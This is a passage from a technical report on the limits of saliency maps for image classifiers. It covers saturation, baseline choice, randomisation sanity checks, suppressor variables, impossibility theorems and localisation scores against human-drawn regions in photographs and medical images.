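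Suppose a pixel on the vehicle's body has a gradient of +0.5 for both the ambulance score and the van score, while a pixel on the stripe has +0.4 for the ambulance score and −0.4 for the van score. The body pixel is brighter in both classes' maps of absolute values. But the gradient of the difference between the two scores is 0 on the body and 0.8 on the stripe. The analyst has to subtract the signed gradients before taking absolute values to find out why the classifier preferred "ambulance" to "moving van".

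### Small changes and saturation

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for small enough changes, the gradient correctly separates inputs that affect the output from inputs that barely do. For a box, the sum of absolute gradients limits how much the score can change. If every value in the box moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the score can change by at most about $\varepsilon \sum |g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. Reaching that maximum can require raising some pixel values and lowering others, depending on the signs of their gradients. Brightening the whole stripe evenly changes the score in proportion to the signed sum, which may be close to zero. SEFA also clips and rescales its maps, so its box values can rank regions but no longer give the size of any effect.

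Larger changes are a different matter because the gradient may have flattened out. Let $x$ be the strength of the stripe, from 0 (painted over) to 1 (vivid), and suppose the classifier's probability for "ambulance" is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)}}$$

| Strength of the stripe | Probability | Gradient | Drop if the stripe is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |
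| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 |

The gradient is close to zero on the vivid stripe, although removing the stripe would lower the probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0. This flattening, called saturation, also disrupts comparisons between photographs. The half-faded stripe has a gradient about 5,500 times that of the vivid one, yet removing it changes the probability half as much. Box saliency can therefore be highest in the photographs the classifier is least certain about.

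In this example, the flattening comes from converting a score into a probability. The score before conversion is $20(x - 0.5)$, whose slope is 20 everywhere, so computing the map from that score solves the problem. However, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) computes the map from the probability. A network can also saturate internally, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the output stopped rising once an input passed 1.

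SmoothGrad's noise may not help much. If $x$ is an average over 2,000 stripe pixels, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each pixel shifts the average by less than 0.005, so the noisy copies all stay on the flat part of the curve.

The opposite error is also possible, where a box is bright but removing the region it marks would make almost no difference. For example, the function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ has slopes of up to 10 but never changes by more than 0.02.

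### Shares of the score

Integrated Gradients avoids this kind of saturation. Because it satisfies completeness, the sum over a box is a share of the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline, so it depends on the baseline. Suppose a linear ambulance score is $S = 4s + 2b$, where the stripe's brightness $s$ is 0.5 and the bodywork's brightness $b$ is 0.9. For a linear score, each region's value is its weight times its distance from the baseline:

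| Baseline | Stripe | Bodywork | Total | Stripe's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Grey (0.5) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
| White (1) | −2.0 | −0.2 | −2.2 | 91% |

Every row uses the same classifier and photograph. The statement "The stripe contributed 53 per cent" is true only in comparison with a black picture. Painting the stripe to match the bodywork would raise the score by 1.6, but none of the rows shows this effect.

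Using the photograph with the stripe painted over as the baseline does give that effect. Only the stripe's pixels differ from this baseline, so they receive the entire difference in the classifier's output, and the sum over the box equals the reliance $R$ for that edit. But an analyst who has the edited photograph can get $R$ without a saliency map by running the classifier on both pictures.

Taking absolute values first breaks the sum, because negative contributions then count as positive ones.

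Bilodeau and colleagues compared two baselines for Integrated Gradients and found that the choice affected how well the method predicted a model's behaviour. They saw no way to know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that every method of this kind defines importance through choices such as a reference, a path or a distribution of perturbations. It recommends reporting those choices with every heatmap.

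### Randomisation tests

A box value can't support any claim about the classifier if the map would look the same for an untrained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one block at a time from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

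Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, and SmoothGrad maps changed when the labels were random. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised every layer of Inception-V3, the architecture Soilis used. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed either. Selvaraju and colleagues could see the cat's stripes in Guided Grad-CAM maps, but a stripe can be bright in such a map whether or not the network has learned anything about ambulances.

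The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels. When they used signed values, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they used absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so features of the photograph appear in the map. An analyst who averages absolute values inside a box therefore discards the signs, which depended most clearly on the weights.

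Edges are a likely reason stripes appear bright in maps that don't depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, passes the responses through a ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby responses are above zero. In an area of uniform colour, that pattern of responses is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes at edges, such as the two long sides of a stripe.

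Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using these tests to rank methods. They prove that random noise gets nearly the best possible score on the usual similarity measure, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Gradient maps of ReLU networks resemble noise, so passing the test is weak evidence in their favour. A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the top layers change, because no change to those layers can make the output depend on a patch of road that the lower layers do not respond to. In experiments that covered salient regions with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better than the gradient, despite doing worse on the randomisation tests.

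The result of a randomisation check also depends on the task and the similarity measure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compares one method's maps before and after randomising the last three layers of a network, and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 but a structural similarity of only 0.45 to 0.56. In a check on 28 images in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), Grad-CAM maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.03, which suggest almost no change and almost complete change respectively.

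In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji doubt that anyone can predict how a saliency map should respond when a model's weights are scrambled. They instead compare maps from checkpoints saved during ordinary training, expecting the map to change when the model's answer does. Their overall score also rewards maps that stay stable when a harmless change to the image leaves the answer the same. Grad-CAM scored highest in most of their experiments, although its maps varied little on datasets of closely related classes.

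These disagreements concern whole maps. For box saliency, an analyst can recompute the box values with random weights and the same outlines, then compare them with the trained network's values. It also helps to compute them from an edge filter, which *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) used as a baseline along with random noise and the image itself. If the stripe is brighter than 95 per cent of same-sized regions with the trained network, 93 per cent with random weights and 94 per cent with the edge filter, most of its brightness probably comes from the image.

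### Suppressor variables

Even a map that depends on the weights can highlight a region that contains no information about the class. Suppose ambulances have brighter paint on their stripes than vans do. The stripe's pixel value is the sum of the paint brightness $s$ and the lighting $d$, so $x_1 = s + d$. A patch of road shows only the lighting, so $x_2 = d$. A classifier can recover the paint brightness by subtraction, $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Its gradient is +1 on the stripe and −1 on the road, so a map of absolute gradient values highlights both regions equally.

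*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same two equations to introduce suppressor variables. A suppressor has no association with the class but helps a model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives lighting and weather as possible examples in photographs.

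They also analyse a case in which subtraction removes only part of the noise. The informative and uninformative features have noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. In the best linear classifier, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}$$

Haufe and colleagues use noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 in their illustration. With those values, a correlation of 0.8 makes this ratio −1.01, so the uninformative feature's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one's. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

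Whether this counts as an error depends on the claim. The classifier relies on the road patch, because darkening that patch alone raises the ambulance score. But it would be wrong to conclude that the road helps to distinguish ambulances from vans. A real change in the lighting would affect the road and the stripe equally and leave the score unchanged. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance: influence on the model's decision, which is reliance, and statistical relation to the target.

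A table of many images might seem to filter suppressors out. In the linear example it does, because the road has the same saliency for both classes and so no correlation with the label. But the protection fails for an example from Gjølbye and colleagues, in which the class depends on whether two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and the suppressor $x_3 = d$, and the model's score is

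$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

The gradient with respect to the suppressor is $s_1 - s_2$. If the signals are standard normal, its absolute value averages 0.66 when they have the same sign and 1.60 when they have opposite signs. In a numeric table, the suppressor's box saliency would therefore correlate strongly with the class, even though the suppressor is unrelated to the class.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on 64 by 64 images in which simple block shapes determine the class. In one version they smoothed the background noise, so that background pixels carried information about the noise on top of the shapes and could act as suppressors. Popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge filters at highlighting the shapes, and different network architectures gave very different maps. But they count highlighted pixels as correct only if those pixels are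 associated with the class, so they may count some highlighted background as false even though the network used it.

Gjølbye and colleagues propose a correction called PatternLocal. It takes a local linear approximation of the model and replaces each weight with a measure of how the corresponding feature varies with the approximation's output among similar examples. In the example with two signals, it reduces the suppressor's importance to zero, and it consistently outperformed the other methods on the XAI-TRIS images. PatternLocal helps find evidence about the class, but a low score for the road would not show that the model doesn't rely on it, since editing the road would still change the output.

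Checking each feature's own association with the class isn't enough either, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out. For example, in one of Clark and colleagues' tasks, every image contains two shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. The two shapes together determine the class, but neither predicts it on its own.

### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a saliency value can show how a model behaves when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, it gives each feature the value it would get from its own function alone.

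A one-feature example shows the difficulty. Let $x$ again be the strength of the stripe, with a baseline of 0 and a photograph at $x = 1$. Two possible models are

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Let $x$ be the strength of the stripe, with $x = 0$ at the baseline and $x = 1$ in the photograph. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph, so completeness requires a value of 1 for the stripe in both. But making the stripe slightly stronger than it is in the photograph raises the output of the first function and lowers the output of the second.

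The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. For a feature with value $x_j$ and a neighbourhood of radius $\delta$ around it, there must be an open interval $(x_j^L, x_j^R)$, inside the range of values the feature can take, such that

$$[x_j - \delta,\ x_j + \delta] \subseteq (x_j^L, x_j^R) \quad \text{and} \quad \mu_j\big((x_j^L, x_j^R) \setminus [x_j - \delta,\ x_j + \delta]\big) > 0$$

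Here $\mu_j$ is the distribution of baseline values for the feature. The condition requires that the baseline sometimes fall outside the neighbourhood the analyst asks about. Read strictly, it also excludes a baseline at the end of the range, so it covers a black baseline only if the input space includes values below black.

The other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough. For each behaviour being compared, the class must include every function that meets two conditions. Inside the neighbourhood, the function follows that behaviour whatever the other features are. Outside the neighbourhood, it is continuous and made of two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions if the behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

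Now suppose an analyst uses the saliency value to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output ignores this feature" and "the output changes with this feature". Specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly accepting the former, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of correctly detecting the latter. Under the two assumptions,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

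A rule that detects reliance at least 90 per cent of the time for every model that has it must, for some model without it, be right no more than 10 per cent of the time. These two worst-case rates can add up to at most 100 per cent, which tossing a coin already achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the result to groups of features, which matters for boxes because each box covers many pixels.

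To find out whether the worst case is rare in practice, the researchers trained ten networks on each of several datasets and checked whether saliency predicted the effect of changing one input by up to 10 per cent of its range. On tables of numbers, gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than chance. On three sets of small images, every method performed close to chance, including those the theorem does not cover. These results are a reason for caution about SmoothGrad, but the image tests changed only one pixel at a time, so they don't show how well mean saliency over a thousand pixels would predict the effect of removing a whole stripe.

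Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a related conclusion for gradients. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the original prediction already does. If the model could be any differentiable function, no finite number of gradients is informative, so gradient maps for 300 photographs would not help. Gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data and leave the implications for images to future work.

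A standard bound shows why curvature matters. If the slope of a one-input function changes at a rate of at most $K$, using the gradient to predict the effect of a change of size $d$ gives an error of at most $Kd^2/2$. For the saturated probability above, $K$ is about 38, so the bound allows an error of up to 19 in predicting the effect of removing the stripe, even though a probability can only range from 0 to 1. If $K$ were 0.1, the error for the same change would be at most 0.05. Few analysts know such a bound for their classifier, so in practice they have to run the classifier on altered pictures.

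*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no ranking meant to hold for more than one trained model can be faithful, stable and complete. If stripes and emergency lights nearly always appear together, one classifier may rely more on the stripes and another, equally accurate, more on the lights. A single ranking that puts one feature above the other is then wrong for one of the classifiers. The analyst can report a ranking for each classifier, or treat the two features as tied.

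### Location and concept

Even if a saliency map gave the exact drop in score from erasing each region, a high value for the stripe would not show that the model uses stripes. Erasing the region removes its orange colour, its shape, its contrast with the door and any lettering on it all at once. The map shows which location matters to the score, and the annotator's label is only one of many possible descriptions of what is there.

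Keeping the three colour channels separate gives a little more information. If the ambulance score rises with red and falls with blue across the whole stripe, it is reasonable to hypothesise that the model relies on the stripe's colour. This evidence covers only small shifts in colour, and SEFA loses it by summing absolute values across the channels.

Edges are harder to capture in a box. A classifier may respond to the difference in brightness between the stripe and the panel, and the saliency then falls on both sides of the boundary. The "stripe" box contains half of it and the "panel" box the other half, although the model uses neither the stripe nor the panel alone. A coarse map makes this harder to interpret because it spreads values over neighbouring parts. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that maps from finer layers start to help when a target covers fewer than about four cells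 of the grid, as a thin stripe or a distant emergency light often would.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that a network may also use evidence that doesn't match any region people would draw. Even a good agreement score between map and outline therefore doesn't identify the concept. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) instead alters a photograph to increase a chosen output, so that people can see what the change looks like as well as where it occurs. If it made the stripe more orange, colour would be a better hypothesis than shape, though someone would still have to name the change and test it.

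### What a low value can mean

A low box value may mean that the classifier does not rely on the feature. It may also result from saturation, a baseline of the same colour as the feature, or positive and negative values that cancel out.

Another possibility is that the classifier can use a second feature instead. If the ambulance score is the larger of two inputs, $\max(\text{stripe}, \text{lights})$, with the stripe at 0.8 and the lights at 1, then both the gradient and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assign the stripe zero. Removing only the stripe doesn't change the score. But if the lights are hidden, the stripe determines the score, and removing both takes it from 1 to 0. The stripe's low value is therefore correct for this photograph but would be misleading about the classifier in general.

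A model can also rely on the absence of a feature. A classifier might recognise moving vans partly by their lack of emergency lights. Annotators can't outline lights that aren't in the photographs, so the feature that matters most might never appear in the table. Clark and colleagues allow for this in their simplest task, where one shape appears at the top left for one class and another at the bottom right for the other. They count both positions as important in every image, because an empty position is as informative as a filled one.

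*What is Missing?* (2026) proposes computing the saliency map for a class on images of other classes. In the van example, this means explaining the van score on photographs of ambulances, where the lights are present and should have negative values. The map must keep its signs, because absolute values would make the lights look like evidence for "moving van". A direct test would add lights to a photograph of a van and measure how far the van score falls.

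### Choosing what to test

Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may be a minor problem in exploratory analysis and debugging, but consider them a serious one where people need dependable explanations, as in safety and law. In exploratory work, a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time needed to test it. A gender table with 78 elements and attributes allows far more edits than anyone would want to make by hand, and box saliency is a quick way to decide which to try first.

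Checking that a saliency map highlights the right region is a poor substitute for testing what the model relies on. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in an example of a malignant tumour. Yet when the researchers removed patches from most to least salient, the model's average confidence over the whole process ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 across methods, compared with 0.51 when patches were removed in random order. Lower is better, so every method did better than chance, but some were much better guides than others.

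An analyst can check how well box saliency guides the testing of a particular classifier by editing some dim features as well as bright ones. If removing the ten brightest features lowers the score no more than removing ten dim ones of similar size, box saliency is not helping the analyst choose what to test.

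## Scoring saliency maps against human regions

So far, this report has treated saliency maps as evidence of what a model relies on and used human-annotated boxes to interpret them. Many researchers instead treat the human region as the correct answer and judge a saliency method by how well its maps match that region. The measures they use are called localisation scores.

The regions have to come from people who haven't seen the saliency map, because any map would score well against regions drawn from its own highlights. This rules out boxes like Soilis's.

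### The scores

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the region. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, define the score over $N$ images, where $S_i$ is the map for image $i$ and $A_i$ is the annotated region:

$$\text{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{brightest pixel of } S_i \text{ lies in } A_i\big]$$

Benchmark code from Facebook also counts near misses as hits, with a default margin of 15 pixels around the region. The margin matters little for a van but a lot for a stripe. For a stripe 100 pixels long and 10 pixels tall, it enlarges the target from 1,000 pixels to about 5,000. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this raises the chance of a random point hitting the target from 2 per cent to 10 per cent.

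Ties for the brightest pixel can also inflate the score. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the evaluation library Quantus counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the region. Methods that give a whole patch the same value can have hundreds or thousands of tied pixels, so they get many chances to hit. Two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, lost most of their advantage when only one of the tied pixels, drawn at random, was scored.

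The energy share uses the whole map instead of one pixel. It is the share of the image's total saliency that falls inside the region:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p \in A} S(p)}{\sum_{p} S(p)}$$

Papers also call this quantity the energy-based pointing game, relevance mass accuracy or the weighting game. The last name comes from *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022), which shows how far it can differ from the pointing game on real photographs. In one photograph, the brightest pixel of the map for "person" was on a person, but only 14.7 per cent of the saliency was. In another, the brightest pixel of the map for "horse" just missed the horse, although 64.6 per cent of the saliency was on it.

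Intersection over union (IoU) works for a map as it does for two annotators' regions, once a threshold has turned the map into a region. If $B$ is the set of pixels above the threshold, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|B \cup A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies in the human-annotated region, and recall is the share of that region that the map highlights. Their harmonic mean, F1, is identical to the Dice coefficient used in medical imaging. *SL-CBM* (2026) proposes a "Compact IoU", which divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone so that large highlighted areas don't inflate the score. This is the same as precision, so a map that highlights a single correct pixel gets a perfect score.

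Average precision avoids choosing a threshold. It lowers the threshold step by step and averages the precision as recall rises, so it depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. The area under the ROC curve, another ranking measure, is the probability that a random pixel inside the region is brighter than a random one outside it. The library InterpretDL calculates both, along with precision, recall and F1 at a threshold of a quarter of the map's maximum, and calls them all "PointGame". A published "pointing game" figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which code produced it.

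Here are two invented maps of the same picture. The annotated box, in bold, covers 6 of the 20 cells.

| Map A | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | **0.3** | **1.0** | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

| Map B | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
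| 2 | 0 | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.8** | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.8** | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| Score | Map A | Map B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | A |
| Energy share | 47% | 83% | B |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum | 0.17 | 0.86 | B |
| IoU, threshold at a quarter of the maximum | 1.00 | 0.86 | A |
| Precision, half the maximum | 1.00 | 0.86 | A |
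| Recall, half the maximum | 0.17 | 1.00 | B |
| F1, half the maximum | 0.29 | 0.92 | B |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.86 | A |
| Area under the ROC curve | 1.00 | 0.93 | A |

In map A, every cell in the box is brighter than every cell outside it, so the ranking is perfect, but more than half the saliency is spread thinly over the background. Map B concentrates its saliency in the box, but its brightest cell is just outside the box. Lowering the threshold from a half to a quarter raises A's IoU from 0.17 to 1.00. An analyst who chose the score after seeing the results could pick one that favored either method.

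The ranking of real methods also depends on which score is used. *READ* (2026) compares maps for video classifiers with boxes around hands and objects in 300 clips. For all three network sizes tested, MambaLRP had the best pointing and overlap scores, while the paper's own method had the best energy share.

None of these scores accounts for distance, so a peak one cell outside the box counts the same as one in the opposite corner. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, add a measure that does, the earth mover's distance. It is the least effort needed to rearrange the map's saliency into a target pattern, where effort is the amount moved times the distance. Their target is a set of soft-edged spots centred on labelled bird body parts, such as the beak and the wing.

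### Chance, a centred blob and a second annotator

A score can't be interpreted without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the fraction of the image that the human region covers. A randomly chosen pixel would get this score on average in the pointing game, and a uniform map would get it in energy share.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore divide the energy share by the region's share of the area and call the result lift, where 1 is the level expected by chance. The two invented maps have lifts of 1.6 and 2.8. On brain scans, their own method typically put only 4.8 per cent of its saliency inside the tumour, but the tumours were so small that the lift was 2.31. On ordinary photographs, the figures were 78.3 per cent and 1.71. Lift cannot exceed one divided by the area share, which is about 2.25 for an object that fills 44.4 per cent of the picture, the average in those photographs,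 so it is safest to compare lifts only for regions of similar size.

IoU also needs an area baseline. A map that highlights the entire picture has an IoU equal to the region's share of the area, so it would have averaged 44.4 per cent on the same photographs. The best of the ten maps compared, Grad-CAM++, averaged 42.75 per cent, so none of the methods did better than highlighting everything. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method was among the lowest, with 26.1 per cent, because it produces compact highlights and the boxes are large, but it had the highest IoU for objects covering less than a tenth of the picture.

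A random point is still too easy to beat. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a blob in the centre of every image can score well without using the classifier. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. Their 368 test cases were photographs that an AI tool had edited in a known region. They compared saliency maps with three controls that ignore the detector: random noise, a centred blob and an edge map of the photograph.

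Their best map only matched the centred blob on location, measured by average precision, even though the blob contains no information about the detector. They then removed the highlighted regions to see whether the detector's score changed. On the edited photographs, 12 of 17 maps beat random noise in this test, but the blob and the edge map did not.

The same study shows that the reference outlines can be wrong. They mark the region each tool was meant to change, but the tools also changed pixels outside it. For one tool, typically 34.5 per cent of the changed area lay outside the outline, compared with 1.14 and 0.19 per cent for the other two. A saliency map that correctly highlighted those stray changes would get a lower score.

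The third baseline is a second person's score against the first person's regions, computed with the same formula used for the maps. For IoU, the second person draws regions, and for the pointing game, they mark a single point. Two annotators don't draw exactly the same regions, so an IoU of 1 is not a realistic target. On thin stripes, where an offset of a few pixels greatly reduces IoU, a map that scored 0.5 could be doing about as well as a second annotator.

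### Chest X-rays and mammograms

Radiologists have provided this kind of human baseline for chest X-rays. Two of them outlined ten types of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, in a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three others then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers compared both sets of outlines with seven kinds of saliency map for a classifier that combined 30 trained networks.

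Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was 24 per cent below the radiologists' and its pointing score was 29 per cent below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76 per cent lower. For consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, its IoU was 128 per cent higher than the radiologists'. That result reflects the human baseline as much as Grad-CAM, since radiologists can disagree about where such areas end. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding they agreed on most, the radiologists' IoU was 0.72.

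The results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, are the hardest to interpret. The classifier recognised them very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969. Yet Grad-CAM's brightest pixel was on the device only 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with more than 90 per cent for the points radiologists chose. The classifier may have used something other than the device, or Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have blurred a thin tube into its surroundings. Small, elongated and irregular findings generally scored lower, which fits the second explanation. The researchers could not tell whether the model or the map caused the mismatch.

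*Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (Cerekci, Alis and colleagues, 2024) used mammograms from 1,496 women with breast cancer and 1,496 without. Three radiologists drew boxes around the cancers by consensus, so there are no separate boxes from which to calculate human agreement. The researchers trained a network on mammograms from three quarters of the women and tested the saliency maps on those from the remaining 748.

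The network found 69 per cent of the cancers. With the usual 15-pixel margin, the pointing score in women with cancer was 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.35 for Eigen-CAM and 0.30 for Grad-CAM++, and the differences were not statistically significant. A random point would probably score much lower, because a lesion 60 pixels across, with the margin added, would cover about 3 per cent of a 512 by 512 image. A map that always marks the middle of the breast would be a harder baseline to beat, but the researchers do not report one.

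The scores rose only slightly, to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.31, when the researchers counted only the cancers that the network had found. The maps must therefore have highlighted the lesion almost as often when the network missed the cancer. The scores for the missed cancers, estimated from the rounded figures, are roughly 0.41, 0.33 and 0.28. The network may have responded to those lesions too weakly to classify them as cancer, or the maps may highlight dense spots regardless of the network's output.

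The network's design may also have lowered the scores. It took two views of each breast, one from above and one from the side, as two channels of a single input. Its late layers combine the two, so Grad-CAM produces one map for both views, although the lesion may be in a different place in each. Cerekci and colleagues scored the views separately, so when the lesion's boxes in the two views were far apart, the map's peak could fall inside at most one of them.

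They conclude that saliency methods often fail to show how a network reaches its decisions. The scores support only the narrower conclusion that a map's brightest point is often not on the cancer. They did not test whether the network used the cancer.

### General benchmarks

*Saliency-Bench* covers eight datasets, including X-rays of luggage, photographs of pets and a gender-classification task similar to Soilis's. People drew the regions for five of them. For the other three, Zhang and colleagues instead used the outline of the whole pet, person or object, which assumes that a good classifier uses all of it. They tested six saliency methods on two convolutional networks. This table gives some of the results for one network, ResNet-18. RISE is one of the methods that hide random parts of the picture.

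| Task | Score | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | IoU | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Gender | Pointing game | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Luggage | IoU | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Luggage | Pointing game | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Objects | IoU | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Objects | Pointing game | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

On the gender task, Integrated Gradients had the highest IoU of the six methods but the lowest pointing score. On luggage, Grad-CAM had the lowest IoU but the highest pointing score. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between IoU and the pointing game for each method on this network, and it ranged from 0.09 to 0.85.

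The results for objects are puzzling. Precision is never lower than IoU, so an average IoU of 0.50 means that, on average, at least half the highlighted area was on the object. A random pixel from that area would therefore fall on the object at least half the time, yet Grad-CAM's brightest pixel did so in only 22 per cent of images. The brightest pixels would have to systematically fall outside the object, which seems unlikely. A processing error is a simpler explanation, and it would be worth rerunning this dataset before relying on its scores.

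People and classifiers may also use different features. Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020), in *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise 17 actors. They asked crowd workers to draw a box around the most recognisable and distinctive feature in each photograph and name it. The 5,354 responses clustered around the eyes for every actor. The network's maps often highlighted the eyes too, sometimes one much more than the other, but they also highlighted forehead wrinkles.

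Sun and colleagues compared the maps with the human annotations by eye and did not calculate a localisation score. A low score would have been hard to interpret. The workers knew many other faces, while the network only had to tell 17 people apart, so they may have found different features useful. The maps also came from Guided Backpropagation, whose output hardly changes when a network's weights are randomised, so the wrinkles may be bright only because they are edges.

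Several papers from 2026 use localisation scores to grade the model instead of the map. *CBM-Bench* (2026) evaluates concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use them to choose a class. The models often predicted a concept accurately although only a modest share of the saliency fell on the corresponding part, which could mean that they recognise the concept from something else. However, the ranking of the six models clearly depended on the saliency method. The rankings from Guided Grad-CAM and from gradients multiplied by pixel values had a correlation of 0.54 on one dataset, −0.03 on another and −0.26 on a third, though these correlations are imprecise with only six models.

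Kibria and Lafond compared two versions of a bird classifier, one of which they had first trained to write captions. The background received 61 per cent of the saliency in the caption-trained version and 69 per cent in the other, which they interpret as less reliance on the background. That interpretation is sound only if the maps are equally faithful for both versions. They found that hiding the most salient areas reduced confidence more sharply in the caption-trained version, which suggests that its maps highlight something it uses. They would have to change the background to test whether that version relies on it less.

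### The four cases

The difficulty in all these studies is that a localisation score depends on two unknowns, what the model relies on and whether the map shows it. Petsiuk and colleagues found a good example with D-RISE, their random-masking method for object detectors, which are models that draw a box around each object and name it. In one photograph, the map for "skis" highlighted the ski poles. If the annotated region is the skis, there are four possibilities:

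| | Map highlights the skis | Map highlights the poles |
|---|---|---|
| Detector relies on the skis | High score, faithful map | Low score, unfaithful map |
| Detector relies on the poles | High score, unfaithful map | Low score, faithful map |

The score measures whether the map matches the human region, not whether the detector relies on that region, so a low score can mean either that the map is bad or that the detector uses context. An unfaithful map can also get a high score. Suppose the skis are the annotated region in 100 photographs, and a detector uses the skis in 60 of them and the poles in the other 40. A perfectly faithful method would have a pointing score of 60 per cent, while a method that always highlighted the skis would have 100 per cent.

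Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring against object outlines assumes the model uses only the object. D-RISE still scores well, with its brightest pixel inside the object's box 97 per cent of the time and inside the object's outline 85 per cent. One would expect this if the detector usually relies on the object and only sometimes on its surroundings.

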